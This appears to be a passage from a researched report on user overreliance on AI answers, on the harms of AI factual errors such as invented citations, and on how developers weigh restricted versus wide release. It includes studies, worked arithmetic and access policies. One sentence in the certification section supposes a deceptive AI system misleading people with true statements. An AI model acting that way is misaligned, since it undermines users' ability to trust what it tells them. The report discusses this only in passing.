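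The researchers measured two things. Calibration is how closely confidence matches accuracy. To measure it, they grouped answers by confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right:

calibration error = sum over groups of (answers in group ÷ all answers) × |average confidence − share correct|

If people give each of ten answers a 90% chance of being right and only six are, the gap between their confidence and their accuracy is 30 percentage points. Discrimination measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer receives a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one, so random ratings score 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

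The models' own confidence scored between 0.75 and 0.78 on discrimination, a measure of how well it separated right answers from wrong ones. People who read the models' ordinary explanations scored about 0.6, only slightly better than guessing. On the multiple-choice questions, they also generally overestimated how often the models were right. The choice of questions may have contributed to the overestimate, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models were unsure, and the models were right on only 50% to 63% of the questions. People used to better performance would guess too high. The choice of questions would not explain people's poor discrimination.

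In the second experiment, the researchers had the models begin their explanations with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". Participants were more confident in an answer when the phrase expressed more certainty. They were also more confident when the explanation was longer (for GPT-3.5, a median of 115 words rather than 34), although the extra length did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones. A research system that writes whole reports may therefore seem more reliable than one that gives the same facts in a sentence.

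Uncertain wording would be informative if it appeared only when a model's internal confidence was low. Steyvers and colleagues simulated this by keeping only responses whose wording matched the model's confidence. Calibration and discrimination both improved, but participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not.

Participants knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Across the multiple-choice experiments, they chose the model's answer 82% of the time. On the questions where they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time and the model was right 39% of the time. Expressing doubt is more likely to help people who can look the answer up or ask someone who knows.

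There is some evidence that expressing uncertainty changes users' decisions. *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025) cites a 2024 experiment in which first-person phrases such as "I'm not sure, but" reduced overreliance and made people's judgments more accurate. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) adds that people's responses to such phrases depend heavily on the exact wording.

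Numerical confidence scores can also fail to help users find errors. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) describes earlier research in which displaying scores brought people's trust closer to the system's accuracy without improving their decisions. People could not tell which answers were wrong among those with similar scores. A model that is right 80% of the time and labels every answer "80% confident" is perfectly calibrated, but its labels do not help anyone find the errors. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) notes that calibration is only weakly correlated with discrimination, the ability to separate right answers from wrong ones, for many of the confidence scores researchers have tested.

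Warren and colleagues ran a much larger experiment, with 5,151 participants, using questions about gardening, mathematics and medicine. They compared answers with no indicator to answers with confidence labels, percentages, sources or other indicators. The indicators slightly changed how accurate and trustworthy participants thought the chatbot was, but these effects disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was correct.

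Outside an experiment, people usually act on an answer before anyone tells them whether it was right, so their first impression matters more for reliance than that disappearance does. A more important limit is that the experiment measured perceptions, and a change in perceived accuracy may not change what people do. People were sceptical of the medical answers whichever indicator they saw.

In interviews with eight people, Warren and colleagues also found that users disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some took a percentage as the chance that the answer was right, while others thought it was the share of the answer that was accurate or that came from the cited source. One took high confidence to mean that the system had already checked the answer, so she wouldn't need to. A user like her would leave a wrong answer unchecked if it were labeled with high confidence.

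In the same researchers' survey of 1,000 US users of AI, most said they verified answers at least some of the time, mainly by searching elsewhere or inspecting sources. They may have overstated how often they check, given how few of Theta's users opened a link. But experience of errors does seem to encourage checking. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), many participants checked answers even when the system gave no sign of uncertainty, because AI had misinformed them before. Some who saw certainty ratings complained that they didn't know how the system had produced them, or that the ratings didn't match the quality of the answers.

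### Marking doubtful text or removing it

A longer answer usually mixes true and false claims, so a single confidence score for the whole is not very useful. *Highlight All the Phrases* (Do, Ostrand and colleagues, 2025) tested ways of marking individual words or phrases. In each of two experiments, 104 IBM employees compared a plain answer with six marked-up versions. Some versions coloured all the text on a scale from red to green according to how well it agreed with a source, some coloured only the doubtful parts, and some added numerical scores.

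The first experiment used an answer about Beyoncé's film roles that was about half false. Participants rated their trust in the system at 2.63 out of 7 when they saw the plain answer, and between 3.21 and 3.62 when they saw the marked-up versions of the same text. Their trust was higher with the markup, although the answer was no more accurate.

Higher trust may have been reasonable, because a system that points out its own errors is more useful than one that doesn't. An exploratory analysis by Do and colleagues gives this some support. Trust rose among participants who had thought the plain answer inaccurate and fell among the few who had thought it accurate.

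However, participants only rated the designs and never had to decide whether a claim was true, so the study doesn't show whether the colours would have stopped anyone from believing a false one. In the first experiment, participants said that colouring every phrase made the answer easier to check, but in the second, which used medical and workplace questions, it was no significant improvement over plain text.

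Do and Geyer tested decisions as well as ratings. They showed biographies written by ChatGPT to 148 employees of their company. On average, 43% of the individual facts in the biographies were false. Each participant read four biographies in one of five versions and, after each biography, judged whether a statement about the person was correct. Participants could consult a linked Wikipedia page.

| Version of the biography | Correct judgments | Trust in the system, out of five |
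|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 78% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

In the experiment, people made significantly more correct judgments when the false parts of a text had been removed or made vague than when they were highlighted. In the vague version, "moving to Paris in 1950" might become "moving to another country in the 1950s". The advantage over plain text was not statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't establish that hiding doubtful claims is better than leaving the text unchanged.

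Surprisingly, highlighting the errors did no better than plain text. Participants who saw the errors highlighted opened the Wikipedia page 37% of the time, compared with 58% for plain text. This difference was not statistically significant either, but if real, it would suggest that people treated the highlighting as a substitute for checking. In an earlier study that Warren and colleagues cite, highlighting uncertain passages reduced overreliance but also led people to reject more correct answers.

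Removing a false claim helps readers even if they are no more alert to errors, because they never see the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto's method, which deletes claims whose confidence scores are too low, works the same way. Do and Geyer used labels from human fact-checkers to decide what to remove, and reviewed the vague versions by hand. An automatic detector would delete some true claims and miss some false ones. Readers who knew that the system removed doubtful claims might trust the remaining errors more, and a developer would need to repeat the experiment with its own detector to find out.

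### When users have to describe the problem

In the experiments so far, researchers chose the questions and participants judged the answers. After release, users must also explain what they want to know. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026), a randomised study in *Nature Medicine*, included this step.

Three doctors wrote ten medical scenarios, such as a student developing a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. They agreed on the best course of action for each, on a five-point scale from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. The researchers then asked 1,298 adults in the UK to imagine themselves as the patient, choose a course of action and name the conditions they had considered.

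Participants were randomly assigned to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that could use any method they would normally use at home. Most of the control group used internet search or their own knowledge. Each group provided 600 responses.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases. The control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the chatbot users.

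On their own, the models were less accurate at choosing the right course of action, which they did in 56.3% of cases on average. People using them did so in fewer than 44.2% of cases, which was not significantly different from the control group. Both groups tended to underestimate how urgent the situation was.

Bean and colleagues searched the conversations to see where the correct information was lost.

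| Cases with at least one relevant condition named | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| By the model, given the full scenario | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| During the conversation with a user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| In the user's final answer | under 34.5% | under 34.5% | under 34.5% |

Some of the first drop came from users leaving out symptoms. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the user's first message gave only part of the necessary information. In seven of those 16, the user supplied more symptoms later. The models also made mistakes. One recommended calling a partial US phone number and, in the same conversation, the Australian emergency number.

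The second drop came after a model had named a relevant condition. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, 34% of them correct. Users listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, 38.7% of them correct. Users were therefore only slightly better at picking out the correct suggestions than if they had chosen at random from the models' lists.

Some errors would have been almost impossible for a user to notice. Two people described very similar symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each user saw only their own conversation, so neither could compare the two answers.

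This study also shows that a release can fail without overreliance. Many users finished without identifying a relevant condition because they ignored a correct suggestion or never received one. Multiplying the error rate by the acceptance rate leaves out these cases. A developer should therefore also measure how often users end up with the right answer, and compare their results with those of people who use whatever they would have used without the system.

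The participants were not ill, so they may have tried less hard than real patients would, or described their symptoms more clearly because they were calm. The models date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues accept that newer models would probably do better on medical benchmarks, but consider it unclear whether users would benefit. In their data, models sometimes scored above 80% on a benchmark while the people using them scored below 20%. Simulated patients could not replace real people in testing either, because their success at naming conditions was unrelated to that of real people using the same model on the same scenario.

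### General warnings and the choice of interface

The simplest measure is a general warning that answers may be inaccurate. It is easy to add and doesn't require the system to identify its wrong answers, but for the same reason it doesn't help users tell wrong answers from right ones. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 900 of them right, and a warning lowers the acceptance rate for right and wrong answers alike from 80% to 70%. Users then reject 10 more wrong answers, but also 90 more right ones. The warning does more good if it leads people to check important answers instead of rejecting them, though checking takes time.

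There is little direct evidence on such warnings. *PaperTrail* (2026), reviewing earlier research, reports that simple disclaimers can be effective if they stay on the screen. It also reports that marking uncertain words or withholding direct answers reduced overreliance, but often slowed people down and did not reliably help them accept right answers and reject wrong ones. This is a second-hand summary that does not give the size of the effect. Kim and colleagues told their participants that Theta was a prototype, and most still accepted its wrong answers. Because every participant was told this, the experiment cannot show whether it made them more careful.

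A warning may also come too late to undo a false belief. At the end of the experiment, Kim and colleagues reminded participants that some of Theta's answers might have been inaccurate. Someone who had accepted Theta's claim that skin contains a higher percentage of water than lungs might still have kept believing it afterward. The main experiments described here measured people's answers within a single session, so they do not show how long such beliefs last.

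Of the measures tested, links to accurate sources have the best evidence for reducing overreliance, though a long explanation may cancel much of the benefit. Expressing doubt only when the model's confidence is low is also promising, especially for users who can look up the answer. Removing doubtful claims may work better than highlighting them, but it requires a detector that can find them.

Explanations make people accept more errors, and extra length makes them more confident without helping them judge accuracy. Research has shown that colour-coding raises trust, but not that it reduces the number of false claims people believe. A developer should not treat higher trust ratings, or users' preference for a design, as evidence of safety.

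Even with sources alone, Kim's participants accepted 68% of wrong answers. The questions were difficult, which inflates that figure, and users of another system might do better. But until a developer has measured how its own users behave, it should assume they will accept most of the errors it has found in testing.

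## The case for restricting release, and the case against

A developer can be right to release a system even if it knows that the system makes errors and that users will believe many of them. The arguments for restricting release rest on different premises, so a reply to one may not answer another. For example, harm to bystanders is still an objection when every user has knowingly accepted the risk.

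### Harm to users

The most direct argument for restricting release is that the system gives some wrong answers, users act on some of them, and the resulting harm outweighs what users gain from the right ones. The experiments on reliance support the first two premises. Whether the third is true depends heavily on what people ask about.

Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues (2021), in *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI*, use the term "impostor effect" for unsafe advice from a chatbot in a situation where bad advice is dangerous. In their example, from a 2018 study of voice assistants, a participant told Siri about taking OxyContin, an opioid painkiller, for back pain, and asked how many drinks would be safe that evening. Siri set an alarm for 10 pm, and the participant concluded that drinking was fine until then. The 2018 study classed the potential harm as death. Nothing in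 Siri's reply was false, so counting factual errors would not have identified the danger.

Dinan and colleagues also cite a World Economic Forum report that sorts health chatbots' information into four levels of risk, from addresses and opening times at the lowest to treatment plans at the highest. The best reply to the argument, which this ranking suggests, is that a developer can restrict the dangerous subject and release the rest. One team they describe trained a classifier to recognise requests for medical advice and had its chatbot answer them with a stock response. Users lose much less this way than if the whole system were closed, but the classifier will miss some requests, and people who have no doctor to ask will also get the stock response.

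### Harm to people who never used the system

A system can also invent claims about identifiable people, as Google's Gemma model did when it made up an accusation of sexual misconduct against a US senator. If someone believes or repeats such a claim, it harms a person who never agreed to the risk. Most people, unlike a senator, can't get a company's attention, and many would never learn what the system had told others about them.

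The harm can be less dramatic. *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report* (Paoli, 2025) describes a report on the shortage of nurses and doctors in a Canadian province, which the consultancy Deloitte wrote for the province. The report cited several fake studies under the names of real researchers, so they appeared to have published findings they never made.

Here too, the developer can block questions about private individuals and give people a way to complain, rather than withhold the whole system. Those measures would deal with someone who asks a chatbot about a neighbour. They would do little for the researchers in the Deloitte case, because whoever asked for sources on nursing shortages wasn't asking about the researchers.

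### False text in the public and scientific record

People copy a system's answers into documents that others rely on, and readers usually can't tell which sentences came from an AI. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2024), in *Do large language models have a legal duty to tell the truth?*, call plausible but inaccurate output "careless speech". They argue that each mistake may be too subtle to matter much, but that the mistakes accumulate and degrade what a society knows.

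There is now good evidence about one kind of careless speech, references to works that don't exist. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) searched scholarly databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from the preprint servers arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN and the journal archive PubMed Central. Some genuine references always fail to match because of formatting faults or obscure sources, but the failure rate was steady until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The researchers treated the rise as caused by language models.

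By August 2025, this excess had reached 0.21% of references on bioRxiv, 0.27% in PubMed Central, 0.39% on arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN. If the trend continued through December, the four collections would have gained 146,932 invented references in 2025. Most affected papers had a small share of unmatched references among many real ones, so a few fraudulent papers do not explain the total. This is the pattern you would expect if authors were accepting a model's suggestions without checking each one.

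Moderators and journals caught few of the invented references. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of the non-existent references submitted to arXiv got past its moderators, who do not systematically check reference lists. The researchers also compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints with their published journal versions and found that 85.3% of the invented references remained.

Another large study found far fewer fabricated references. *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026) summarises work by Topaz and colleagues in *The Lancet*, who identified 4,046 among the 125.6 million references (about 0.003%) in biomedical papers from January 2023 to February 2026. Some of the gap comes from averaging over the early years, when the problem was small. Much of the rest probably comes from method, since Topaz and colleagues counted references they had identified as fabricated, while Zhao's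 team estimated a statistical excess. The true rate is therefore very uncertain, but both studies show an increase. In the *Lancet* data, one paper in 2,828 contained a fabricated reference in 2023, one in 458 in 2025 and one in 277 in early 2026.

Smaller studies show the same rise. *HalluCitation Matters* (Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe, 2026) found invented references in nearly 300 papers from three leading language technology conferences in 2024 and 2025. Half of those papers came from the most recent conference. In computing education, *Testing Our Foundations* (2026) found 17 invented references in one conference's 2026 proceedings, up from 3 the year before, but describes them as relatively rare.

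Governments have made the same mistake. In April 2026, South Africa published a draft national AI policy in which at least six of the 67 sources were invented. According to Scroll.in, the minister responsible thought staff had most likely included AI-generated citations without checking them, and the draft became the first government document to be withdrawn over AI hallucinations. The withdrawal left the country without a formal framework for governing AI, according to The Next Web. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge in the United States found that the health department had based its policy on teenage pregnancy on citations that do not exist. That finding does not by itself establish that an AI wrote them.

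This is strong evidence that false text enters the record and stays there, but a much weaker reason for a particular laboratory to hold back a particular system. Finished chatbots were available to everyone throughout this period, and nobody has shown that research systems contributed more than a tiny share of the false text. A prototype that resembles those chatbots and reaches a few thousand people would hardly change the total. The case for restricting release is stronger for a system built to write scientific text, such as Meta's Galactica. *Galactica’s dis-assemblage* (Chartier-Edwards, Grenier and Goujon, 2025) recounts how Meta withdrew the system's public demo within days.

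### Releases that cannot be undone

Developers usually discover important faults after release. They can correct or close a system they still control, but not copies of the weights that people have already downloaded. A developer that expects to learn more soon therefore has a reason to wait before releasing the weights, even if the system looks good on present evidence, provided that further evidence could change the decision.

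Waiting also does irreversible harm. Someone who needs an answer this month gains nothing from a better system next year. Factual errors in an old model matter less as people switch to newer ones, though they don't have to switch. The argument that release is irreversible is a good reason to keep a model on the developer's own servers at first, but it doesn't justify barring all outside use.

### What developers know and users do not

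A new user who sees one fluent answer doesn't know about the hundreds of failures the developer has seen. People can only consent to a risk they understand, so a developer that doesn't disclose a serious fault it knows about can't defend itself by saying that users chose to take part. Commercial pressure may make disclosure less likely. In an announcement from the University of Oxford (2024), Wachter argues that current incentives push companies to limit their liability and maximise profit, not to make models more truthful.

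Telling people about the faults works only if they read what the developer tells them, and Dinan and colleagues expect many users to skip a thorough list of caveats. They cite research that found privacy notices of intermediate length informed people best. One sentence naming the worst known fault, such as a tendency to get drug doses wrong, would probably do more good than ten pages of test results.

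Users also know things the developer doesn't. A pharmacist can say which mistakes would reach a patient and which a colleague would catch, but a developer won't learn this if it doesn't let outsiders use the system.

### What restriction costs

Any restriction that stops wrong answers from reaching people also stops right ones. The people who lose most may be those with the fewest other sources of help. Zhao and colleagues found that researchers whose papers contained invented references had published much less before 2023 than comparable researchers (62% less on arXiv), but the gap had closed by 2025. This fits other research in which AI helps inexperienced researchers most. But the finding is poor evidence that science benefits, because the extra papers include the ones with invented references, and the comparison can't show that AI caused the increase.

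Another reason benefits are easy to undercount is that people misled by a chatbot can complain, while people who would have had a useful answer from an unreleased system don't know what they missed. Dinan and colleagues also review evidence that people weigh losses more heavily than equal gains and hold algorithms to higher standards than they hold other people. They warn against deciding on release from imagined harms alone, and they intend their framework to block beneficial research only in extreme circumstances.

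A measurement of harm means little until the developer compares it with what people would do without the system. They might search the web, ask a relative or guess, all of which also produce errors. But in the medical trial by Bean and colleagues, chatbot users did no better than people who used their usual methods.

Another argument for release appeals to choice. Adults may take advice from horoscopes and opinionated friends, so it seems odd to forbid them a research system that is right most of the time. Dinan and colleagues describe the underlying conflict as one between respecting people's choices, including ones they are likely to regret, and protecting them from the results. The argument is persuasive when users know roughly how often the system fails and bear the consequences themselves. That is true of a volunteer who has seen the error rate, but not of a patient whose clinic uses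 the system without mentioning it. The argument also doesn't address the harm to researchers whose names appeared on studies they never wrote.

Outsiders also need access to check the developer's claims. In 2020, Google researchers cited safety as a reason for not offering a public demonstration of their chatbot Meena. Google didn't release the model either, and Dinan and colleagues note that this made the published experiments hard to reproduce. A laboratory that is the only one testing its system can choose questions that favor it, perhaps without meaning to.

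This argument supports giving outside researchers access, which a developer can do without releasing the system to everyone. But a developer that picks its own examiners may leave out hostile ones, who find faults that friendly examiners don't look for. Reproducing an experiment also requires the same version of the model to remain available, and a developer can change or retire a hosted model at any time.

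### Weighing harm against information

Some faults are so rare that only wide use will reveal them. Whether this justifies a wide release depends on how much the developer learns from each additional user and how much harm the release causes.

A hypothetical system answers 6% of questions incorrectly, and its users rely on 40% of those answers. Each user asks five questions a day. The developer can offer the system to 10,000 users or run a trial with 200 participants.

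| Per day | 200 participants | 10,000 users |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 50,000 |
| Wrong answers | 60 | 3,000 |
| Wrong answers that people act on | 24 | 1,200 |
| Margin of error on the error rate, if someone checks every answer | ±1.5 points | ±0.2 points |
| Chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 50,000 answers | 2% | 63% |

The margins come from the usual formula for a 95% confidence interval, where p is the error rate and n is the number of answers checked:

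margin = 1.96 × √(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With p = 0.06 and n = 1,000, the margin is about 1.5 percentage points, so after one day of the small trial the developer knows the error rate is probably between 4.5% and 7.5%. That is precise enough for many decisions. For example, if the developer had hoped for 2%, it already knows the system is not ready.

Harm grows in proportion to the number of answers, while precision grows only with the square root. The public release leads people to act on 50 times as many errors as the trial does, but its estimate is only about seven times as precise. Halving the trial's margin of error would take 4,000 answers and result in people acting on 96 errors, and halving it again would take 16,000 answers and result in people acting on 384. The first thousand answers add far more precision for the harm they cause than later answers do, which is a strong reason to begin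 with a small trial.

In practice, the small trial compares even better, because the precision of the estimated error rate depends on how many answers someone checks. At five minutes each, checking 1,000 answers takes about 83 hours, and checking 50,000 takes more than 4,000. A developer with 10,000 users would probably still check only 1,000 answers, and would learn no more about the average error rate than from the small trial.

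The formula assumes that the answers are independent, but five questions from one person tend to resemble each other. A modest correlation of 0.1 between them would widen the trial's margin to about 1.7 points. A more serious problem is that the 200 volunteers may not ask the same kinds of questions as the public, and recruiting more volunteers like them would not fix this.

Rare errors reverse the advantage. The small trial has only a 2% chance per day of producing an error that occurs once in 50,000 answers. A 95% chance takes about 150,000 answers, by the same arithmetic as for a test that finds no errors. The small trial would need 150 days to collect that many, while the public release would need three. But the error would occur about once a day in public use. That hardly matters if the error is a wrong film date, but it would be intolerable if the error is a fatal drug combination,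 and a clean result from the small trial would have given almost no warning of it.

Even 150,000 answers help only if someone recognises the error among them. No developer will check that many by hand, so in practice finding the error depends on users noticing and reporting it. The experiments on reliance give little reason to expect this of users without expertise in the subject.

Targeted testing can often replace wide use. Suppose the rare error arises only when people ask about combining two medicines, and that one question in a thousand does so. The system then fails on one in 50 of those questions. A tester who asks 150 of them has a 95% chance of seeing the error, the same chance as from 150,000 ordinary questions, without any user acting on a wrong answer. The argument for wide use therefore rests on faults that nobody has thought to look for. Such faults exist, but a developer should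 not cite them as a reason for public release until it has tested for the dangers it can already identify.

### How the answer changes

The example so far gives all errors equal weight and leaves out what users would do without the system. Either simplification can change the decision.

Users of the system act on a wrong answer to 2.4% of their questions. If they would otherwise search the web and act on a wrong answer 4% of the time, the public release prevents 800 such errors a day, and delaying it lets those errors continue. If they would otherwise call a staffed helpline whose mistakes mislead them 0.5% of the time, the release adds 950 errors a day. Whether the same system reduces errors therefore depends on what its users would otherwise rely on. Developers often know the system's error rate to a decimal place but have never measured the alternative's.

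Now suppose that the alternative is web search, but that the system's errors are worse. Of the 1,200 errors that people act on each day, 12 are serious. Web search would have led to 2,000 errors, two of them serious. If one serious error is as bad as w ordinary ones, the system does more harm when

1,188 + 12w > 1,998 + 2w

that is, when w is more than 81. If the worst outcome is a wasted afternoon, the release is clearly an improvement. If it is a death, almost anyone would put w far above 81, and the developer should keep the system away from the questions that produce serious errors. It might still release the rest. Severity can rule out the small trial as well, since 24 wrong drug doses a day would be unacceptable unless the researchers corrected them before anyone acted.

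If a release can't be reversed, a fault can keep doing harm long after the developer finds it. Suppose one fault causes 120 of the 1,200 errors a day. If the model runs on the developer's servers and the repair takes a week, people act on 840 more errors before the harm stops. If the developer has released the weights and a third of use continues on old copies, 40 errors a day persist, or 14,600 a year. Small trials are therefore most valuable before the weights are released, because the developer can't fix every copy afterwards.

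The harm may also be irreversible. A user who gets a wrong film date can look it up again, but an invented reference in a published paper stays there until someone corrects the paper, even if the model has since been fixed or withdrawn.

These figures are only as accurate as the estimates behind them, and reliance and severity are especially hard to estimate in advance. The figures are mainly useful for showing which unknown would change the decision, so that the developer can measure that one first.

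### Truthfulness standards before and after release

So far the developer has judged its own system, although it has an interest in the result. In *Truthful AI*, Evans and colleagues proposed giving part of this task to outside institutions. A certification body would test whether a system was reliably truthful before deployment. After deployment, an adjudication body would rule on particular statements that people challenged. Both would look only for negligent falsehoods, which a system of the time could have avoided.

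Evans and colleagues decided against judging systems by the damage their falsehoods cause, because tracing damage is expensive and people often don't realise that a falsehood has harmed them. They would let the minimum standard rise as the technology improved. They also discuss setting different standards for different uses, which could allow a research system that did not yet meet the standard for a medical product. Companies could run the scheme themselves, or governments could impose it.

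Each stage suits one of the two kinds of error in the calculation. A certifier can estimate the rate of a common error from a few thousand answers but will probably miss an unforeseen fault that occurs once in 50,000 answers. An adjudicator can deal with that fault once a user reports it. Neither stage helps with a falsehood that no tester encounters and no user recognises.

Critics of the proposal worry that a certificate would make people trust a system beyond what the certifier had checked. It might also lead a deceptive system to mislead people with true statements. For the accidental errors considered here, the main danger is excess trust. In the worked example, cutting the error rate from 6% to 4% would leave users worse off if the certificate raised their reliance on wrong answers from 40% to more than 60%. A certifier would therefore have to measure reliance as well as truth, but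 the proposed standard covers only what a system states.

Other critics doubt that any institution can certify truth rather than accepted opinion. A sixteenth-century certifier would have approved leeches for fever. These critics add that modern fact-checkers have wide discretion over which statements to check and how literally to read them. Defenders of the proposal answer that most questions people ask are uncontroversial, and that AI systems get many of these wrong too. They would judge an evaluator by its whole record against the available alternatives, not by its most famous mistakes. This argument seems right for registration deadlines and drug doses, where a certifier could begin, but it is less reassuring about politics.

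Evans and colleagues themselves warned that political interests could capture the evaluators and use them for censorship and propaganda. They suggested several competing evaluators, or decentralised ones modelled on Wikipedia. One critic replied that the more influential an evaluator becomes, the more likely some group is to capture it, so having several only improves the odds that one stays independent.

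The United States has since provided a partial test. Under an executive order of July 2025 (Federal Register, 2025), federal agencies may buy only language models that meet two principles. One, "truth-seeking", requires models to be truthful when users ask for facts and to prioritize historical accuracy and scientific inquiry. Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025) reports that models must also acknowledge uncertainty where the evidence is incomplete or contradictory. Taken alone, this principle is close to what a developer worried about hallucination would write.

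The order's title, however, is "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", and David Sacks, then the president's adviser on AI, described its main target as diversity, equity and inclusion. The guidance that followed in December was milder. Axios found it read more like ordinary rules for high-risk contracts and used the word "woke" only when citing the order's name. This history shows that a government can adopt a reasonable definition of truthfulness for a partisan purpose, and that the officials who apply it may answer to the politicians who wrote it, though it doesn't show that the standard has made any model less accurate.

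## Limiting who may use the system and for what

A developer that wants outside users but can't yet trust its system's answers can restrict who uses the system and for what. Capping the number of users limits how many wrong answers people receive. Choosing users who know the subject should lower the share of wrong answers they accept, and excluding dangerous subjects limits the damage when they do accept one.

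### The eight parts of a release decision

Dinan and colleagues propose that researchers work through eight topics before releasing a conversational model, and illustrate the topics with two hypothetical releases. In both, a team has trained a model with several billion parameters, mostly on English conversations from the internet. In the first, the team publishes the weights so that other academics can reproduce and extend its work. In the second, it also opens a small demo on a website, where people without technical training can chat with the model.

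| Topic | Publishing the weights | Opening a small demo |
|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Let academics reproduce the results and build on them | Study how people talk to the model, or show the public its abilities and limits |
| Audience | Hard to predict in size; probably people who can program | As large as the team allows; may include anyone |
| Envisioned impact | Review what followed similar research; consider products that others might build | Review what followed similar research |
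| Impact investigation | Estimate how often the model misbehaves, using automatic tests or human raters | Do the same, then run a trial with a few people who resemble the intended users |
| Wider viewpoints | Consult researchers elsewhere, perhaps at a workshop | Ask the trial users for comments |
| Policies | A restrictive licence, release on request or release in stages | A minimum age, a password, a cap on users and the power to revoke access |
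| Transparency | A model card, which is a standard document giving intended uses and test results | A short notice saying that this is a machine, who made it, what it is for and what harm it could do |
| Feedback | A public page for fault reports, which the team monitors | A way to report problems from inside the demo |

Dinan and colleagues focused mainly on offensive and unsafe replies, so a developer worried about factual errors has to fill in some of the rows differently.

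A statement of intended use is informative only if it excludes some uses. "Research" excludes almost none. A specific purpose, such as "finding out whether historians notice errors in summaries of parish records", excludes medical questions and makes it clear whom the developer should invite. Dinan and colleagues also ask whether the planned form of release is necessary for the purpose. Reproducing an experiment requires the weights, or at least a version that stays the same, but the study of historians requires only password-protected access for the participants.

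People who download weights probably understand the limits of language models better than visitors to a website do, which may make them more cautious in general. But knowledge of the subject matters more for catching factual errors, and a programmer is no better than anyone else at spotting a wrong drug dose. Limiting access to subject experts makes the results harder to generalise, because a system that historians use safely may still mislead schoolchildren.

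Liang, Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *The Time Is Now to Develop Community Norms*, describe the possible audiences as rings, with trusted colleagues at the centre, approved applicants around them and the public outside. The groups become less trusted and more diverse towards the edge, so colleagues are the easiest to supervise but the least likely to raise the questions that outsiders will ask.

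Dinan and colleagues suggest anticipating harm by looking at the effects of earlier research and by asking how a science-fiction author would turn the project into a dystopia. For a system that answers questions, it is probably more useful for the developer to list the wrong answers that would do the most damage and test for those first. Experts in the subject, and people whom the answers might describe, can add items the developer wouldn't think of.

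A cap on the number of users works best with a limit on how many questions each can ask. Solaiman describes a common method, rate limiting, in which each user has an allowance that refills over time. If 500 users can each ask 20 questions a day, the system gives at most 10,000 answers a day. If 6% of those are wrong and people act on 40% of the wrong ones, they act on at most about 240 errors a day. Without the allowance, one user could connect the system to a busy website, and the cap on users would no longer limit the number of answers.

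Accounts also let the developer send a correction to the person who received an answer if it later finds in its logs that the answer was false. The logs will contain private questions, so users have to agree beforehand to having them kept and reviewed.

Dinan and colleagues would revoke abusive users' access to the demo, or everyone's if the team discovered a new potential for harm. The team can decide in advance what counts as such a discovery. For instance, after one confirmed serious error about medicines, it could block questions on that subject until it has repaired and retested the system.

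Liang and colleagues would also widen access at each stage only after there has been enough time for analysis and the model has met a set standard. For factual error, the standard might be that the developer checks 1,500 answers and finds no serious errors, which puts the true rate of serious errors below about 0.2% with 95% confidence.

User reports can't replace this check, because people report only the errors they recognise.

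Few of these controls work for published weights. The team can require people to request the weights and explain their plans, but someone then has to read and judge each request, which Dinan and colleagues warn could take a lot of effort. Once the team shares the weights, it depends on recipients to keep their promises.

### What a developer gives up by restricting access

Solaiman describes a trade-off between scrutiny and control. A chat website shows only how the system replies to each question. Researchers can learn more through a programming interface, and can sometimes train the model further, while the developer can still track and limit what they do. Releasing the weights allows the most thorough research, but anyone who has them can also remove the developer's filters.

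Besides weakening scrutiny, restricting access leaves decisions about the technology with a few large companies. It also means that fewer kinds of people help to develop the system, which makes it more likely to work badly for everyone else. If all the invited testers write in English, they won't discover the failures in Spanish that Gardner found in the voting study.

Even when nobody can download the files, an approved user can get around restrictions by lending out a password or sharing a screen. Solaiman still considers such barriers worthwhile because they make sharing harder. But they do less against factual error than against misuse. Someone who wants to generate spam needs access to the system, while a false statement can mislead people who see only a copied answer, without the warnings that came with it.

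Some licences, such as those for the language model BLOOM and the image generator Stable Diffusion, prohibit particular uses. But the owner has to discover a breach and pay to pursue it, and can't see what people do with downloaded copies. A ban on medical advice may deter a hospital supplier with lawyers, but is unlikely to deter someone asking about their own symptoms.

### GPT-2, Meena, LaMDA and Sparrow

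OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages in 2019, mainly to prevent misuse. It feared that people would use the larger versions to write fake news, impersonate others in emails or automate abuse on social media. According to *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI released a version with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May, 774 million in August and 1.5 billion in November.

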